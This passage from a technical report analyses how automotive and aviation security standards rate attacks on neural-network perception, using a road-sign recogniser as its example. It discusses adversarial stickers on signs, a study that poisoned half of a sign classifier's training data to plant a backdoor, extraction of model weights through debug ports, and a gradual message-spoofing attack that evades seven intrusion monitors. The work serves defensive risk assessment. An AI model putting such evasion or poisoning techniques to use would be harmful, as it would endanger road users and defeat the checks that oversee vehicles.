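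The standard's worked example, in Annex H, is a headlamp system that uses a camera to dip the beam when another car approaches. In *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) take two assets from it, the lamp request and the information about approaching cars. Both are messages between control units. In one threat scenario, an attacker blocks the message about approaching cars and the headlamps stay dipped. A roadside light that the camera mistakes for a car could probably have the same effect. An analysis of the messages alone would miss that attack, because every message on the car's network would be genuine.

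Abouelnaga and Jakobs analyse a case even closer to the sign recogniser, a function that restricts a car's speed using traffic information. They use the method of EVITA, a research project that predates the standard. The architecture includes sensors in the vehicle, but the assets they list are wired infrastructure, roadside units, wireless communication data and authorisation keys. Physical modification of the roadside units is outside EVITA's scope. A reader who used this case as a template for a camera-based function would need to add both the camera and the sign to the list of assets.

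### The threat list in UN Regulation 155

Annex 5 of UN Regulation 155, reprinted in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), lists the threats that manufacturers must consider. None of its entries mentions a trained model, weights or training data, but several are close enough for an analyst to use.

| Attack on the sign recogniser | Nearest entries in Annex 5 | How well they fit |
|---|---|---|
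| Sticker on a sign | 32.1, manipulating the information a sensor collects; 6.1, accepting information from an untrusted source | Loosely: the first has a magnet on the gearbox as its example, the second concerns communication channels |
| Changed weights in the car | 5.2, manipulating data or code held in the vehicle; 25.1, falsifying the parameters of key functions | Well |
| Copied weights | 19.1, extracting proprietary software | Partly: the entry describes product piracy, not preparation for another attack |
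| Poisoned training data | 27.1, supplies engineered to enable an attack; 12.3, software manipulated before an update | Partly: both concern the finished product |

The magnet is the best precedent for the sticker. A magnet held near a gearbox sensor changes the physical quantity that the sensor measures, without anyone having to alter data inside the vehicle. A sticker does much the same to a camera. However, the magnet is on the car, and the entry's heading refers to physical manipulation of systems, so a manufacturer could argue that nobody has manipulated its system if the sticker is on the council's sign.

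The entry on untrusted sources avoids that argument, but the regulation pairs it with an unsuitable mitigation. The vehicle must verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives, and a metal sign has no digital signature to verify.

Annex 5 describes its list as a baseline, so a manufacturer may add attacks on a model or its training data. An update that would add them for every manufacturer does not seem close. In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed changes to the list concerning operator risks. The summary on GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), a page that tracks the regulation, mentions spoofed messages, injected code, denial of service and viruses, but no attack on a model or its training data.

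### Threat scenarios, impact and attack paths

A threat scenario describes the cause of the damage. For the sticker, it could read "an altered road sign causes loss of integrity of the recognised speed limit, and the car exceeds the real limit." Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe integrity as data being complete and intact, without unauthorised or accidental modification. One could object that no data lost its integrity in this case, because the camera recorded the altered sign faithfully and the network computed its output as designed.

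The objection is weaker here than the corresponding one in aviation, where DO-356A explicitly excludes physical attacks. The regulation's magnet example shows that an attacker can corrupt sensor information from outside the electronics. It makes sense to count the recognised limit as compromised when an attacker has made it differ from the real one. Under the narrow reading, security and safety engineers could both leave the sticker unanalysed, like the lines painted beside the runway.

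The analyst then rates the safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety rating must follow the injury classes in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard. A company may add other impact categories, such as its own losses, and could then rate the theft of the weights directly.

A car at 80 km/h has about seven times the kinetic energy it has at 30 km/h ((80/30)² ≈ 7.1). A fatal collision with a pedestrian is plausible, so "severe" is a reasonable safety rating. The opposite error, reading a motorway limit as 30, could cause sudden braking and a rear-end collision, which is a separate damage scenario with its own rating. As with severity in aviation, both ratings depend only on what the vehicle does with the component's output.

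Attack path analysis identifies the ways an attacker could bring about the threat scenario. Analysts can work down from the scenario, usually with an attack tree, or up from known weaknesses. For a misread limit, the paths include the sticker, a forged message on the car's network, a replaced model file and poisoned training data. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the example in the standard uses the highest feasibility rating among them, so one easy path is enough to set the result. A manufacturer that omits the sticker may therefore get a reassuringly low rating based on paths it has already secured.

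An analysis that works upwards from weaknesses is harder to do for the network than for the rest of the item. Yang and colleagues say that a function-level analysis covers hardware configurations, software versions, communication channels, interfaces and internal connections. The analyst cannot learn from any of these which altered signs the network misreads, so somebody has to run the attack to find out.

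### Three ways to rate the sticker

ISO/SAE 21434 defines attack feasibility as the ease with which someone can carry out an attack path (TTVMA, 2026). Feasibility is rated very low, low, medium or high, and a high rating means that the attack takes little effort. Annex G of the standard gives three example methods for choosing the level.

The simplest method rates an attack's feasibility only by its vector, meaning how close the attacker has to get. Attacks over a network are rated high, those from an adjacent position medium, those needing local access low, and those needing physical access very low. The idea is that remote attackers are more numerous and face less risk.

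A sticker on a sign has no obvious place on this scale. The attacker must physically go to the sign, which suggests a very low rating. However, the attacker never touches the car and may be far away when the car reads the sign. If the scale measures distance from the item, "adjacent" is at least as good a description, which would make the rating medium. The categories came from computer security, where "adjacent" usually means something like the same local network, so neither rating is clearly right.

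The second method borrows the exploitability formula of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to score software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V is the attack vector, C is the attack complexity, P is the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and U is whether a user has to do something. Each level of these factors has a fixed weight, and levels that make an attack easier have larger weights. A value of E up to 1.05 gives a very low rating.

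Suppose the sticker is a complex attack (0.44) and needs neither privileges (0.85) nor user action (0.85). With a physical vector (0.20), E is 0.52 and the rating is very low. With an adjacent vector (0.62), E is 1.62, which is above the limit, so the rating is at least low. Counting driving past the sign as a user action would reduce U to 0.62 and E to 1.18 for the adjacent vector, which is still above the limit. Whether the sticker gets the lowest rating therefore depends on the choice of vector, as it did in the first method.

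The third method adds up the effort an attack takes. Analysts call the total the attack potential, and it has five factors. These are the example values:

| Factor | Levels and values |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0; up to 1 week 1; up to 1 month 4; up to 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
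| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 gives a high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Suppose an expert (6) needs up to a month (4) to design and test the sticker, using public information (0) and a laptop and printer (0), and the sign stands unguarded by a public road (0). The total is 10 and the rating is high. If the design requires confidential knowledge of the network, the total is 17 and the rating is medium. If it requires strictly confidential knowledge, the total is 21 and the rating is low. These factor levels are illustrative assumptions, not taken from the standard or a published assessment, and another analyst could defend different ones.

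The example risk matrix in Annex H converts these ratings into risk values. For a severe impact, very low feasibility gives 2, low gives 3, medium gives 4 and high gives 5.

| Method and assumption | Score | Feasibility | Risk value for severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector, physical | none | Very low | 2 |
| Attack vector, adjacent | none | Medium | 4 |
| CVSS, physical | 0.52 | Very low | 2 |
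| CVSS, adjacent | 1.62 | At least low | At least 3 |
| Attack potential, public knowledge | 10 | High | 5 |
| Attack potential, confidential knowledge | 17 | Medium | 4 |
| Attack potential, strictly confidential knowledge | 21 | Low | 3 |

The sticker, the sign and the network are the same in every row.

Attack potential is the most informative of the three methods, because it at least takes into account what the attacker needs. But the rating is very sensitive to facts that nobody has established. If designing the attack takes five weeks instead of four, the value for time goes from 4 to 17, the total from 10 to 23 and the rating from high to low. Few manufacturers could say in advance which of those times applies to their network. Experiments with physical attacks can provide some of the missing evidence, but only for the networks and conditions tested.

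The window of opportunity is also ambiguous. The sign is always accessible, which suggests a score of 0. An analyst who takes the factor to mean access to the item could argue that the attacker also needs time with a car to test the sticker, and rate the window moderate. That adds 4 points and lowers the rating to medium.

Once someone publishes a working pattern, a layman can print it in an afternoon and stick it on another sign. If the pattern still works there, every factor scores 0. The total of 21 for strictly confidential knowledge would then apply only to the first attacker, and the manufacturer would have a low feasibility rating on file for an attack that anyone could repeat.

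### From the risk value to a decision

A manufacturer can avoid a risk, reduce it, share it or retain it. For the sign recogniser, the manufacturer could avoid the risk by never letting the cruise control raise the car's speed based on a sign alone. It could reduce the risk by comparing each sign with a map, or by retraining the network on altered signs. It could share the risk through contracts or insurance, which pay for damage but don't prevent it.

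The risk value matters because companies tie these decisions to a threshold. Breier and Hou (2026) say in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that, in their experience, it is common to reduce risks rated 3 or higher. With this threshold, a manufacturer that classed the sticker as a physical attack would get a value of 2 and write no requirement, while one that used attack potential with public knowledge would get 5 and have to reduce the risk.

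The analyst should then rate the path again with the protection in place, and may have set a target for that rating in advance (the targeted attack feasibility, or TAF). The new rating is fairly simple for a signature check on the model file, because the attacker now needs a signing key or a way around the check. Retraining is harder to rate. It might raise the time an expert needs from one month to four, which would move the total from 10 to 23, but only an attempt to attack the new network could show that. A map comparison might force the attacker to look for a street where 80 is believable, and none of the five factors directly measures how hard that is.

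### The cap on physical attacks

Breier and Hou show that the rating methods give attacks requiring physical access a very low rating regardless of how well the manufacturer has protected its product. They study hardware attacks on control units: reading secrets from power consumption, disturbing a chip so that it skips a check, and using debug ports left open after development. The attack-vector method assigns a very low rating to any attack that requires physical access. In the CVSS method, V is 0.20 for a physical vector, and the product of the other three weights is at most 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.556. E is therefore at most 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.556 = 0.91, which is below the 1.05 limit for a very low rating.

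A key that is shared by a whole fleet and exposed through an open debug port therefore gets the same rating as a key inside a carefully tested security chip. The standard's example for choosing a cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) also relies on the attack vector, so it gives physical attack paths the lowest levels.

The attack-potential method has no such cap, but Breier and Hou find it unstable. They rate four hardware attacks against unprotected implementations, first for the person who develops the attack and then for followers with different access. One attack, an electromagnetic pulse that disrupts a check on new software, scores 27 for the first attacker. It scores 11 for a follower who owns the car or has bought a spare unit, 15 for a follower in a workshop, and 21 for an unauthorised follower who has to reach someone else's car. These scores cover all four feasibility ratings, although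 the chip is the same each time. For a major impact, the risk value therefore ranges from 1 to 4.

They also examined ten published attacks on automotive components, such as keyless entry systems and gateways. All ten succeeded and needed physical access for the hardware step, yet the attack-vector and CVSS methods would rate the feasibility of every one very low. Because they chose the ten attacks and included only successful ones, the sample can't be used to estimate how often such attacks work. It does show that a very low rating is not evidence that an attack is impractical.

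This result applies to the sign recogniser's model file. If an attacker buys a used camera unit and reads its memory through an open debug port, the first two methods rate the feasibility of that step very low. Breier and Hou's reference values for such a read-out total 3 for a follower with a spare unit, and at most 13 under any of their access assumptions, so the feasibility rating is high in every case.

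The read-out also undermines the sticker attack's lower feasibility ratings, the totals of 17 and 21, which were based on the assumption that knowledge of the network is confidential. That assumption fails if anyone with a second-hand camera can extract the weights. Breier and Hou recommend treating knowledge as public unless there is evidence that an attacker needs controlled information that a spare unit would not reveal. Under that rule, the manufacturer can claim the 7 or 11 points only after testing the lock on the debug port, and perhaps also the chip's resistance to power measurements, since researchers have recovered model parameters from such measurements.

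Breier and Hou do not extend the cap from hardware attacks to the sticker, so applying it there is an inference. Their reference values cover attacks on genuine control units, and they state that sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation of feasibility. The arithmetic holds for any path with a physical vector, but the categories do not make clear whether a sticker is such a path.

If an analyst classes a sticker on a road sign as a physical attack, the low rating is harder to justify than it is for an attack on hardware. Opening a control unit usually affects one car, unless it reveals a secret that other cars share, whereas a sticker affects every passing car that runs the same network while it stays on the sign. Having to be there in person deters attackers somewhat, but someone standing at a road sign attracts less attention than someone taking apart another person's dashboard.

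### Putting numbers on a poisoned sign classifier

The ratings so far rest on judgement. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to base them on measurement instead, with a classifier for German road signs as the test case. They used a published attack toolbox to poison half of the training data, planting a backdoor intended to make the network assign images to one chosen class. They recorded the damage and the attacker's effort.

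Accuracy fell from 0.94 on the original dataset to 0.06 on the poisoned one. Average precision fell from 0.96 to 0.02, average recall from 0.94 to 0.02, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.94 to 0.01. Schröder and Breier calculate total damage by subtracting each of the four scores from 1 and adding the results. They report 4.62 for the poisoned dataset, but the correct sum is 0.94 + 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.99 = 3.89. A total above 4 is impossible under this method because each of the four terms is at most 1. They also report 0.1 for the clean dataset, where the correct sum is 0.22.

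Even after the correction, the attack scores close to the maximum on their scale. But the scale counts much the same failure four times, since a network that gets nearly every image wrong will do badly on all four metrics. It also leaves out what the car does with a wrong answer, and an impact rating under ISO/SAE 21434 depends on that.

The effort was harder to express because Schröder and Breier found no common scale for its measures. The attack took 21 steps by their count, 1,037 seconds of training time (about 17 minutes), 9% of a desktop computer's processor and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. They concluded that an analyst has to interpret these quantities separately.

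Attack potential combines time, skill and equipment into one total, using weights that a committee chose. In the example values, confidential knowledge and bespoke equipment each add 7 points. That may be a workable convention, but nobody derived it from attacks on neural networks. A measurement may also capture little of the effort an attack requires. The 17 minutes cover the training run, but not the time an attacker would need to reach the supplier's data or to get half of it changed unnoticed.

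Changing half of the training set severely limits what the experiment can tell a manufacturer, because an attacker who can do that already has a great deal of control over the supplier. The authors also deliberately left the network without countermeasures, to find the greatest damage and the least effort. The paper gives no separate score for the attacked network on clean images, which is what the supplier would see in an ordinary test. If the backdoor ruined those results too, the supplier would notice before delivery.

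The rating for poisoning depends on access even more than the rating for the sticker does. Suppose that poisoning takes a proficient attacker (3) up to a week (1), with confidential knowledge of the dataset (7) and standard equipment (0). A labelling contractor with unlimited access scores 11, which means high attack feasibility. An outsider with a difficult window of opportunity scores 21, which means low feasibility. These levels are again assumptions.

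The attack-vector method would rate the feasibility of the outsider's attack as high if the break-in came over the internet. A manufacturer that used this method for both attacks, and classed the sticker attack as physical, would conclude that corrupting a supplier's training data is easy and that putting a sticker on a road sign is hardly feasible.

### Attacks that monitors miss

None of the three methods accounts for whether the car would detect the attack. Mairaj ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, propose a correction. They simulated a lane-keeping system and an attacker who alters one value on the car's internal network, the reported distance from the lane centre. The attacker records normal traffic, fits a statistical model to it, then shifts the reported value gradually so that it still looks normal. The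 simulated car drifted 1.25 metres from its intended path, crossing the lane edge, which was 0.9 metres from that path.

Seven intrusion monitors were each set to raise false alarms on 1% of normal samples, and none flagged more than 2.4% of samples during the hidden attack. The best monitor flagged 66% to 100% of samples during cruder attacks, such as random values or a replayed recording. The standard's example calculation nevertheless gives the hidden attack and four crude ones the same risk value, 5.

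The example formula in the standard is R = 1 + I × F, where I and F are numbers for impact and feasibility. Mairaj ud din and Ahmed add a third factor:

R = 1 + I × F × E

E is the share of attacked samples that the best monitor fails to flag. When impact is severe and feasibility is high, I × F is 4. The hidden attack, with an E of about 0.98, then keeps a risk of 4.91, while a replayed recording, with an E of 0.21, drops to 1.83. The authors present the formula as their own extension to the standard. They tested it on network traffic, not on a model that interprets images.

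The formula would probably change little at first for the sign recogniser. The camera unit sends a genuine, correctly formatted message that contains the wrong limit, so a monitor looking for forged traffic would not detect it. E is then close to 1 and the risk barely changes. Because E can never exceed 1, the formula can lower a risk but not raise it, even when the analyst has already rated a sticker attack very low.

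It becomes more useful, and more risky, if the car also compares signs with a map. Suppose the comparison flags 60% of altered signs in a test. E is then 0.4, and a risk of 5 falls to 2.6. But the attacker chooses the sign, and could pick one on a road that the map doesn't cover. The comparison would flag nothing there, so E would be 1 and the risk would still be 5. As with the runway detector's cross-checks, the relevant detection rate is the one at the worst place an attacker could find.

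The formula also treats detection as if it were prevention. In the simulation, a monitor detected with certainty an attack that blocked the lane measurement, which reduced the attack's risk to 1, but the car still left its lane for about a second. An alarm protects people only if the car or the driver can respond in time, which E does not measure.

### Whether a company can simply choose better scales

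The best defence of ISO/SAE 21434 is that these numbers are optional, because Annex G is informative and only offers examples. The standard requires a feasibility rating for each attack path but lets users choose the scale. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe it as presenting "WHAT, not HOW". A company could decide that altered road scenes never count as physical access, or add a factor for how much a network's output changes under attack. One aim given in the standard's introduction is to let engineering keep up with new technology and evolving attack methods (ISO, 2021), and a scale fixed in 2021 would have served that aim badly.

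Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023) report in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* that most companies use their own adaptations of the TARA. They drew on their own industry projects and on discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies. Because companies adapt the method, the distortions in the example methods don't prove that any particular manufacturer has rated a sticker attack wrongly. Breier and Hou note that their proof would also have to be repeated for a company with other scales.

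However, the freedom mainly helps people who already know that the examples fail. An analyst who has never considered an altered sign has no reason to change the scale for it, and neither the asset definition nor Annex 5 gives one. Engineers have proposed extended TARA methods that do, but companies have to find these methods themselves.

Separate scales also make results hard to compare. Grimm and colleagues list consistency within and between organisations as an open challenge, and knew of no common format for exchanging TARA results. Breier and Hou cite an industry critique that found inconsistency even within the attack-potential method, where analysts interpreted the window of opportunity in very different ways.

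For the sign recogniser, this disagreement could arise within a single project. The camera supplier treats its weights as confidential, scores the sticker attack at 17 and reports a risk of 4. The car maker buys one of the cameras second-hand, reads out the weights, scores the same attack at 10 and reports a risk of 5. If the car maker instead uses the attack-vector method, it gets a risk of 2 and asks the supplier for nothing. Unless their contract specifies a method, both can claim to have followed the standard.

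## Security assurance levels and security testing

If the camera supplier retrains the sign recogniser to withstand stickers, the car maker needs a reason to believe that the retraining worked. Engineers call such reasons assurance. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) follows an international standard in defining assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The confidence comes from rigour, meaning how many kinds of checks the developer makes, how deep each one goes and how independent the checkers are.

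Assurance is confidence that a control works correctly, which is separate from how strong the control is. A signature check with a long key is a strong control, but there is little assurance that it works if one programmer wrote it in a hurry and nobody reviewed it. A four-digit PIN is still a weak control even if three independent teams have confirmed that the code compares the digits correctly.

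Aviation and the car industry both grade assurance in levels, so that developers put the most effort where an attack would do the most harm. In most of the graded work, developers examine requirements, code and interfaces. A neural network's resistance to an adversarial sticker depends on its weights, so a developer can do all of that work to the highest level and learn very little about whether the network would resist one.

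### The aviation scale

DO-356A has four security assurance levels (SALs). Wind River, which makes avionics operating systems, reproduces the definitions in its white paper *A Security Strategy for Avionics Systems* (2022).

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| SAL 0 | No protective effect |
| SAL 1 | Minimum assurance, suitable for additional protection or hardening |
| SAL 2 | Close to SAL 3 on security-specific objectives, much less demanding on development |
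| SAL 3 | Strongest assurance; every assurance objective in the document applies |

The developer assigns a security assurance level (SAL) to each security measure, not to the aircraft or the system, so the runway detector could have a signature check at one level and an altimeter comparison at another. A matrix that combines the severity of a threat condition with the level of threat determines whether measures are needed. A catastrophic effect is acceptable only if the level of threat is extremely low. A hazardous effect is acceptable up to a low level and a major effect up to a moderate one, while a minor effect is always acceptable. The matrix doesn't determine the SAL. The Aerospace Industries Association says only that SAL 3 is for the more severe threat conditions.

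Lomas (2025), in *Pen testing avionics under ED-203a*, a blog post from a security testing company, describes a score for effective protection that runs from 0 (none) to 30 (very high). The score depends on how much preparation an attack needs, when it is possible, and what skill and tools it takes. The security assurance level (SAL) separately classifies how much confidence the developer can have in the protection. Lomas warns against confusing the SAL with the similarly named design assurance level in the safety standard DO-178C.

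Installing a false model file in the runway detector might have a catastrophic effect, so the signature check would plausibly need SAL 3. The developer would have to look for vulnerabilities in the check, follow a secure coding standard, and have testers try to break it. Source code review was also a SAL 3 objective in the draft that the standards committee discussed in September 2017, according to minutes from RTCA (2017). All of these activities are useful here because the signature check is ordinary software.

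It is less clear whether a developer can assign a SAL to the network's own resistance. Retraining the detector on pictures of false lines makes an existing function harder to fool but adds no new one. The committee argued over a similar case at the same meeting, when Thales asked whether hardening the interfaces or source code of older software counts as a security measure. Michel Messerschmidt of Airbus answered that a measure need not add functionality. Dan Johnson of Honeywell regarded hardening as part of the assurance work, and Martin Call of Boeing called it a grey area.

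The published definition of SAL 1 mentions hardening, which favours treating the retraining as a measure. But SAL 1 is the level for extra protection, and Call complained that the draft version of it seemed useless. An applicant who wanted to rely heavily on the retraining to protect against a catastrophic effect would presumably need SAL 2 or 3, and so would need objectives that make sense for model weights. In 2024 the Aerospace Industries Association asked for assurance levels covering the aspects unique to machine learning, including the protection of training data.

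### Annex E and the sticker

Annex E of ISO/SAE 21434 introduced cybersecurity assurance levels, which run from CAL1 to CAL4. The analyst determines a level for each cybersecurity goal, a top-level statement of what the item must be protected against. In the annex's example, the level depends on the threat's impact and the attack vector, the measure of how close an attacker must be that also caused problems in the feasibility ratings.

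Breier and Hou report that, for a physical attack vector, the example assigns CAL1 when the impact is moderate or major and CAL2 when it is severe, the lowest levels available for those impacts. Violating a goal such as "an altered road sign must not raise the car's speed" has a severe impact, so the goal gets CAL2 if the analyst classes a sticker on the sign as a physical attack. An attack over the internet with the same consequences would get the same level or a higher one. Assurance may therefore be least rigorous for the attack that exploits the neural network most directly.

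Krzeszewski (2024), who works at the components maker Eaton and co-convenes the joint ISO/SAE working group, explains in *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS, & PWI 8477 V&V* that a CAL is meant to be set early and stay stable. It is therefore based on the attack vector, because a feasibility rating changes as soon as the developer adds a control. An attack through a debug port, for example, still requires physical access however well the port is locked. Using the vector is a sensible way to avoid circular reasoning about attacks on a car's electronics. For a sticker, however, the stable fact that matters is that anyone on the street can place one, and classifying the attack as "physical" conceals this.

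The inheritance of cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs) may reduce the effect. Each cybersecurity requirement takes the CAL of its parent goal and is allocated to a part of the architecture, such as a control unit. Wooderson says developers then work on each part to the highest CAL among its requirements. The sign recogniser's camera unit accepts updates over the air, so a goal about forged updates will probably give the whole unit a higher CAL than a goal about the sticker would.

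This helps only if the network counts as part of the unit. If the car maker buys the trained model separately and allocates only the sticker requirement to it, the model stays at CAL2. Even when the whole unit gets a higher level, the extra effort goes into the activities that scale with the level, and the unit's developer could devote all of it to the update software.

A manufacturer that follows ISO/SAE 21434 has to meet all of the standard's requirements at every cybersecurity assurance level (CAL), from CAL1 to CAL4. The CAL only justifies how broadly and deeply the manufacturer does so.

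### The new specification and the targeted attack feasibility

The joint working group began developing the idea further in November 2022, in ISO/SAE PAS 8475. A PAS (publicly available specification) is valid for three years and can be extended once for three more. According to Krzeszewski, the group has cut the scale to three levels (basic, intermediate and advanced). The level will still depend on the parameters in the 2021 standard, so physical vectors will probably still give a low result.

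A manufacturer may also take account of fixed features of the design if it justifies doing so. In Krzeszewski's examples, a unit that communicates directly with other vehicles has the highest fixed risk, and an immobiliser behind a secure gateway has less. This approach could underestimate the risk to a camera behind the gateway, because anyone beside the road can put something in front of it. But his list of permitted factors also includes accessibility, exposure and operational environment, which a manufacturer could use to argue for raising the sticker's level.

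Wooderson proposes making the assessor more independent as the CAL rises. CAL1 would require no independent assessment. At CAL2, the assessor would have to come from outside the team and report to a different superior. At CAL3, the assessor would have to be independent of the whole department in management, resources and release authority. For a neural network, this independence would reduce the temptation to overlook a bad test result, but it wouldn't help the assessor decide which tests to request.

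In Krzeszewski's account, the draft's levels apply only to parts of clause 9 (concept) and to clauses 10 and 11 (development and validation). They do not apply to threat analysis, continuous monitoring, production or clause 5, whose requirement on tools is the closest the standard comes to covering the training environment. A recogniser with an advanced level would therefore need no more care over its training servers than one with a basic level. Krzeszewski adds that the draft did not discuss off-the-shelf components, which leaves out the pre-trained networks many developers start from.

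PAS 8475 also introduces the targeted attack feasibility (TAF), the attack feasibility rating that should remain once the controls are in place. TAF concerns the strength of the controls, and a manufacturer can give it to a supplier as a target. TAF 1 means medium feasibility, TAF 2 low and TAF 3 very low. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected the concept to appear in an informative annex, which would make it optional.

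The car maker and the camera supplier lacked a target like this. With public knowledge of the network, the sticker attack scored 10 under the attack-potential method, which is a high feasibility. The car maker could ask for TAF 2, a total of at least 20, and the supplier would know how much harder the attack has to become. But a supplier that used the attack-vector method and classified the sticker as a physical attack would rate its feasibility very low. It would then meet TAF 3, the strictest target, without changing the network, so the target is only meaningful if the contract also specifies the rating method.

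For hardware attacks, Breier and Hou propose three levels of proof that an attack step is hard. The developer may argue the point at H0, but must document it with an evaluation summary at H1 and demonstrate it with reviewable test results at H2. The required level depends on the attack's impact and its "leverage", which replaces the attack vector. Leverage is extended if the attack's result carries over to other vehicles or defeats something that other protections rely on. Major or severe impact with extended leverage requires H2. Describing the countermeasures does not count as evidence at H1 or H2, because a description shows that protection exists but not how strong it is.

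Reading the weights out of one camera exposes the weights of every camera of that type, so this step would need H2 even if its CAL were low. Breier and Hou do not apply the scheme to altered road scenes, but the reasoning seems to fit because one sticker affects every passing car with the same network. A supplier's statement that it has retrained the network describes a countermeasure.

### An open question about suppliers

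The working group has not settled how a CAL should scale the work of different companies in the supply chain, which Wooderson lists as an open challenge. ISO/SAE 21434 applies to everyone from car makers to chip designers, so it is hard to write one definition that they can all use. Formal proofs about hardware are useful to a chip maker but cannot be applied to a whole vehicle, and some methods for deriving test cases only make sense for software.

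He suggests a separate profile for each tier, agreed among the companies in it. The tiers he names are the car maker, the component supplier, the software supplier, the hardware supplier and the vendor of chip designs. A company that labels images or sells pre-trained networks isn't on the list. The nearest tier is software, where a profile would naturally require code analysis, and a labelling company may have no code to analyse.

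Wooderson also asks whether a CAL should be linked to independent security evaluation, which industries such as smart cards already use. Suppliers could then share the cost of an evaluation, since a car maker could build on the one its chip supplier has paid for. The usual complaints are that evaluation is slow, expensive and hard to scale to the variety of automotive parts. It would be even slower and more expensive for a component whose weights change with every retraining.

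Publication of PAS 8475 has slipped several times. Krzeszewski expected it in October 2025, and in December 2025 Wooderson expected it in the first quarter of 2026. *Road vehicles* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, lists a draft dated July 2026. The British standards body, BSI, still lists the specification as in approval on its committee page, *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*, where the latest published standard is dated 25 November 2026.

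### What each security test can find in a trained network

Aviation distinguishes verification, which checks that a security requirement is met, from refutation, which takes the attacker's side and tries to show that the system is vulnerable. *Guidelines and Considerations Around ED-203A / DO-356A Security Refutation Objectives* (Butcher, 2021), written for a British aerospace research programme, sets out the refutation objectives. The developer must analyse the system for new vulnerabilities, test how exposed they are, and keep plans and results that explain every discrepancy.

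Refutation suits neural networks better than verification, because nobody can write a complete requirement for what a runway or a road sign looks like. DO-356A lists penetration testing, fuzzing, static and dynamic code analysis and formal proof as refutation activities. Butcher notes that the list is not exhaustive, so an applicant could add a search for images that mislead the network. The draft of PAS 8475 lists much the same tests for cars, plus requirements-based and interface tests.

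Requirements review takes little effort and can find the most important omission. A reviewer who asks what the sign recogniser must do when someone has altered a sign will often find that no requirement covers this. The reviewer can also reject "shall be robust to attacks" as untestable and ask for a stated kind and size of alteration. Requirements review can't establish whether the network meets the requirement.

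The methods for turning requirements into test cases are harder to apply to a neural network. The PAS draft mentions equivalence classes, where a tester groups similar inputs and tries a few from each group, and boundary value analysis, where the tester tries values on either side of a limit. For a function that rejects speeds above 130, the tester would try 130 and 131. A person would put all undamaged 30 km/h signs in one class, but the network may classify two nearly identical pictures differently. The network also has a boundary between "30" and "80", but nobody knows where it is, and finding it is most of the attacker's work.

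**Code analysis** examines the inference software. Static analysis can find a buffer overflow in the image decoder without running it, and dynamic analysis can detect one while the program runs. Neither method examines the weights, which are millions of numbers with no individual meaning, so neither can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one that uses the same code.

**Fuzzing** generates many altered inputs and monitors the system for unusual behaviour. It works well for finding malformed images that crash the decoder. But a network that misreads a 30 speed-limit sign as 80 doesn't crash, so the fuzzer needs a rule for recognising wrong answers, such as that slight changes to a picture must not change the speed limit the network reads.

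Even with that rule, random changes are a poor way to find misleading images. Suppose a very simple model scores a 32 × 32 colour image by multiplying each of its 3,072 values by +w or −w and adding the results. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can change every value by a small amount ε in the harmful direction, which moves the score by 3,072 × ε × w. If a fuzzer instead changes each value by ε up or down at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by only √3,072 × ε × w, so the deliberate change is about 55 times as effective. Real networks are more complicated, but many behave roughly like this over small changes. A tester therefore needs a search guided by the network's weights, or at least by its outputs for earlier attempts.

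Vulnerability scanning compares the software in a product with lists of published flaws. It can find an outdated image library or a faulty driver for the hardware accelerator. A model that a supplier trained for one car will not normally appear in these lists, so a scan will not normally reveal the model's tendency to misread certain stickers.

Penetration testing comes closest to what an attacker would do. Testers could find an open debug port on the camera unit, read out the model file or install a different one. Lomas recommends giving testers the source code, documentation, instrumented equipment and access to the designers. For a neural network, they would also need the weights and preferably the training data.

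Testers work within an agreed scope. Lomas describes physical attacks as irrelevant to airworthiness security, so a contract based on the usual reading of DO-356A would exclude attacks such as lines painted beside a runway. The testers could then do excellent work without ever showing the camera a misleading image.

The aviation rules may require a tool that could fail to detect a vulnerability, such as a static analyser, to be qualified, but they exempt scripts used only to carry out attacks. This exemption makes sense when the tester can see that an attack has failed. It is risky for a program that searches for misleading images, because an error in the program can make it miss them, and the only symptom is that the network looks robust.

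### Coverage and clean scans

Aviation developers also measure how much of the program their tests have exercised. The strictest common measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can independently change the decision's outcome. Butcher shows that even conventional software can meet this requirement and still be vulnerable. In his example, a set of tests reaches 100% coverage and finds no faults. When the testers run the same set again without resetting the program between tests, coverage is still 100%, but a buffer overflows.

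Code coverage is even less informative for a neural network. The inference software mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a single picture of a road sign can run nearly every line. If the program replaces negative values with zero, as many networks do, that picture will probably exercise both outcomes of that decision. The team could therefore reach nearly full coverage with one test, without testing any other road sign.

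Testers could instead count the artificial neurons that become active during the tests. This at least concerns the model, but the network's behavior depends on which neurons are active together. A layer of 100 neurons, each on or off, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 10³⁰, while ten well-chosen pictures might activate every neuron at least once. The network can also read one picture correctly and misread another that activates the same combination. Coverage is still useful for finding parts of the code or the model that the tests never touched.

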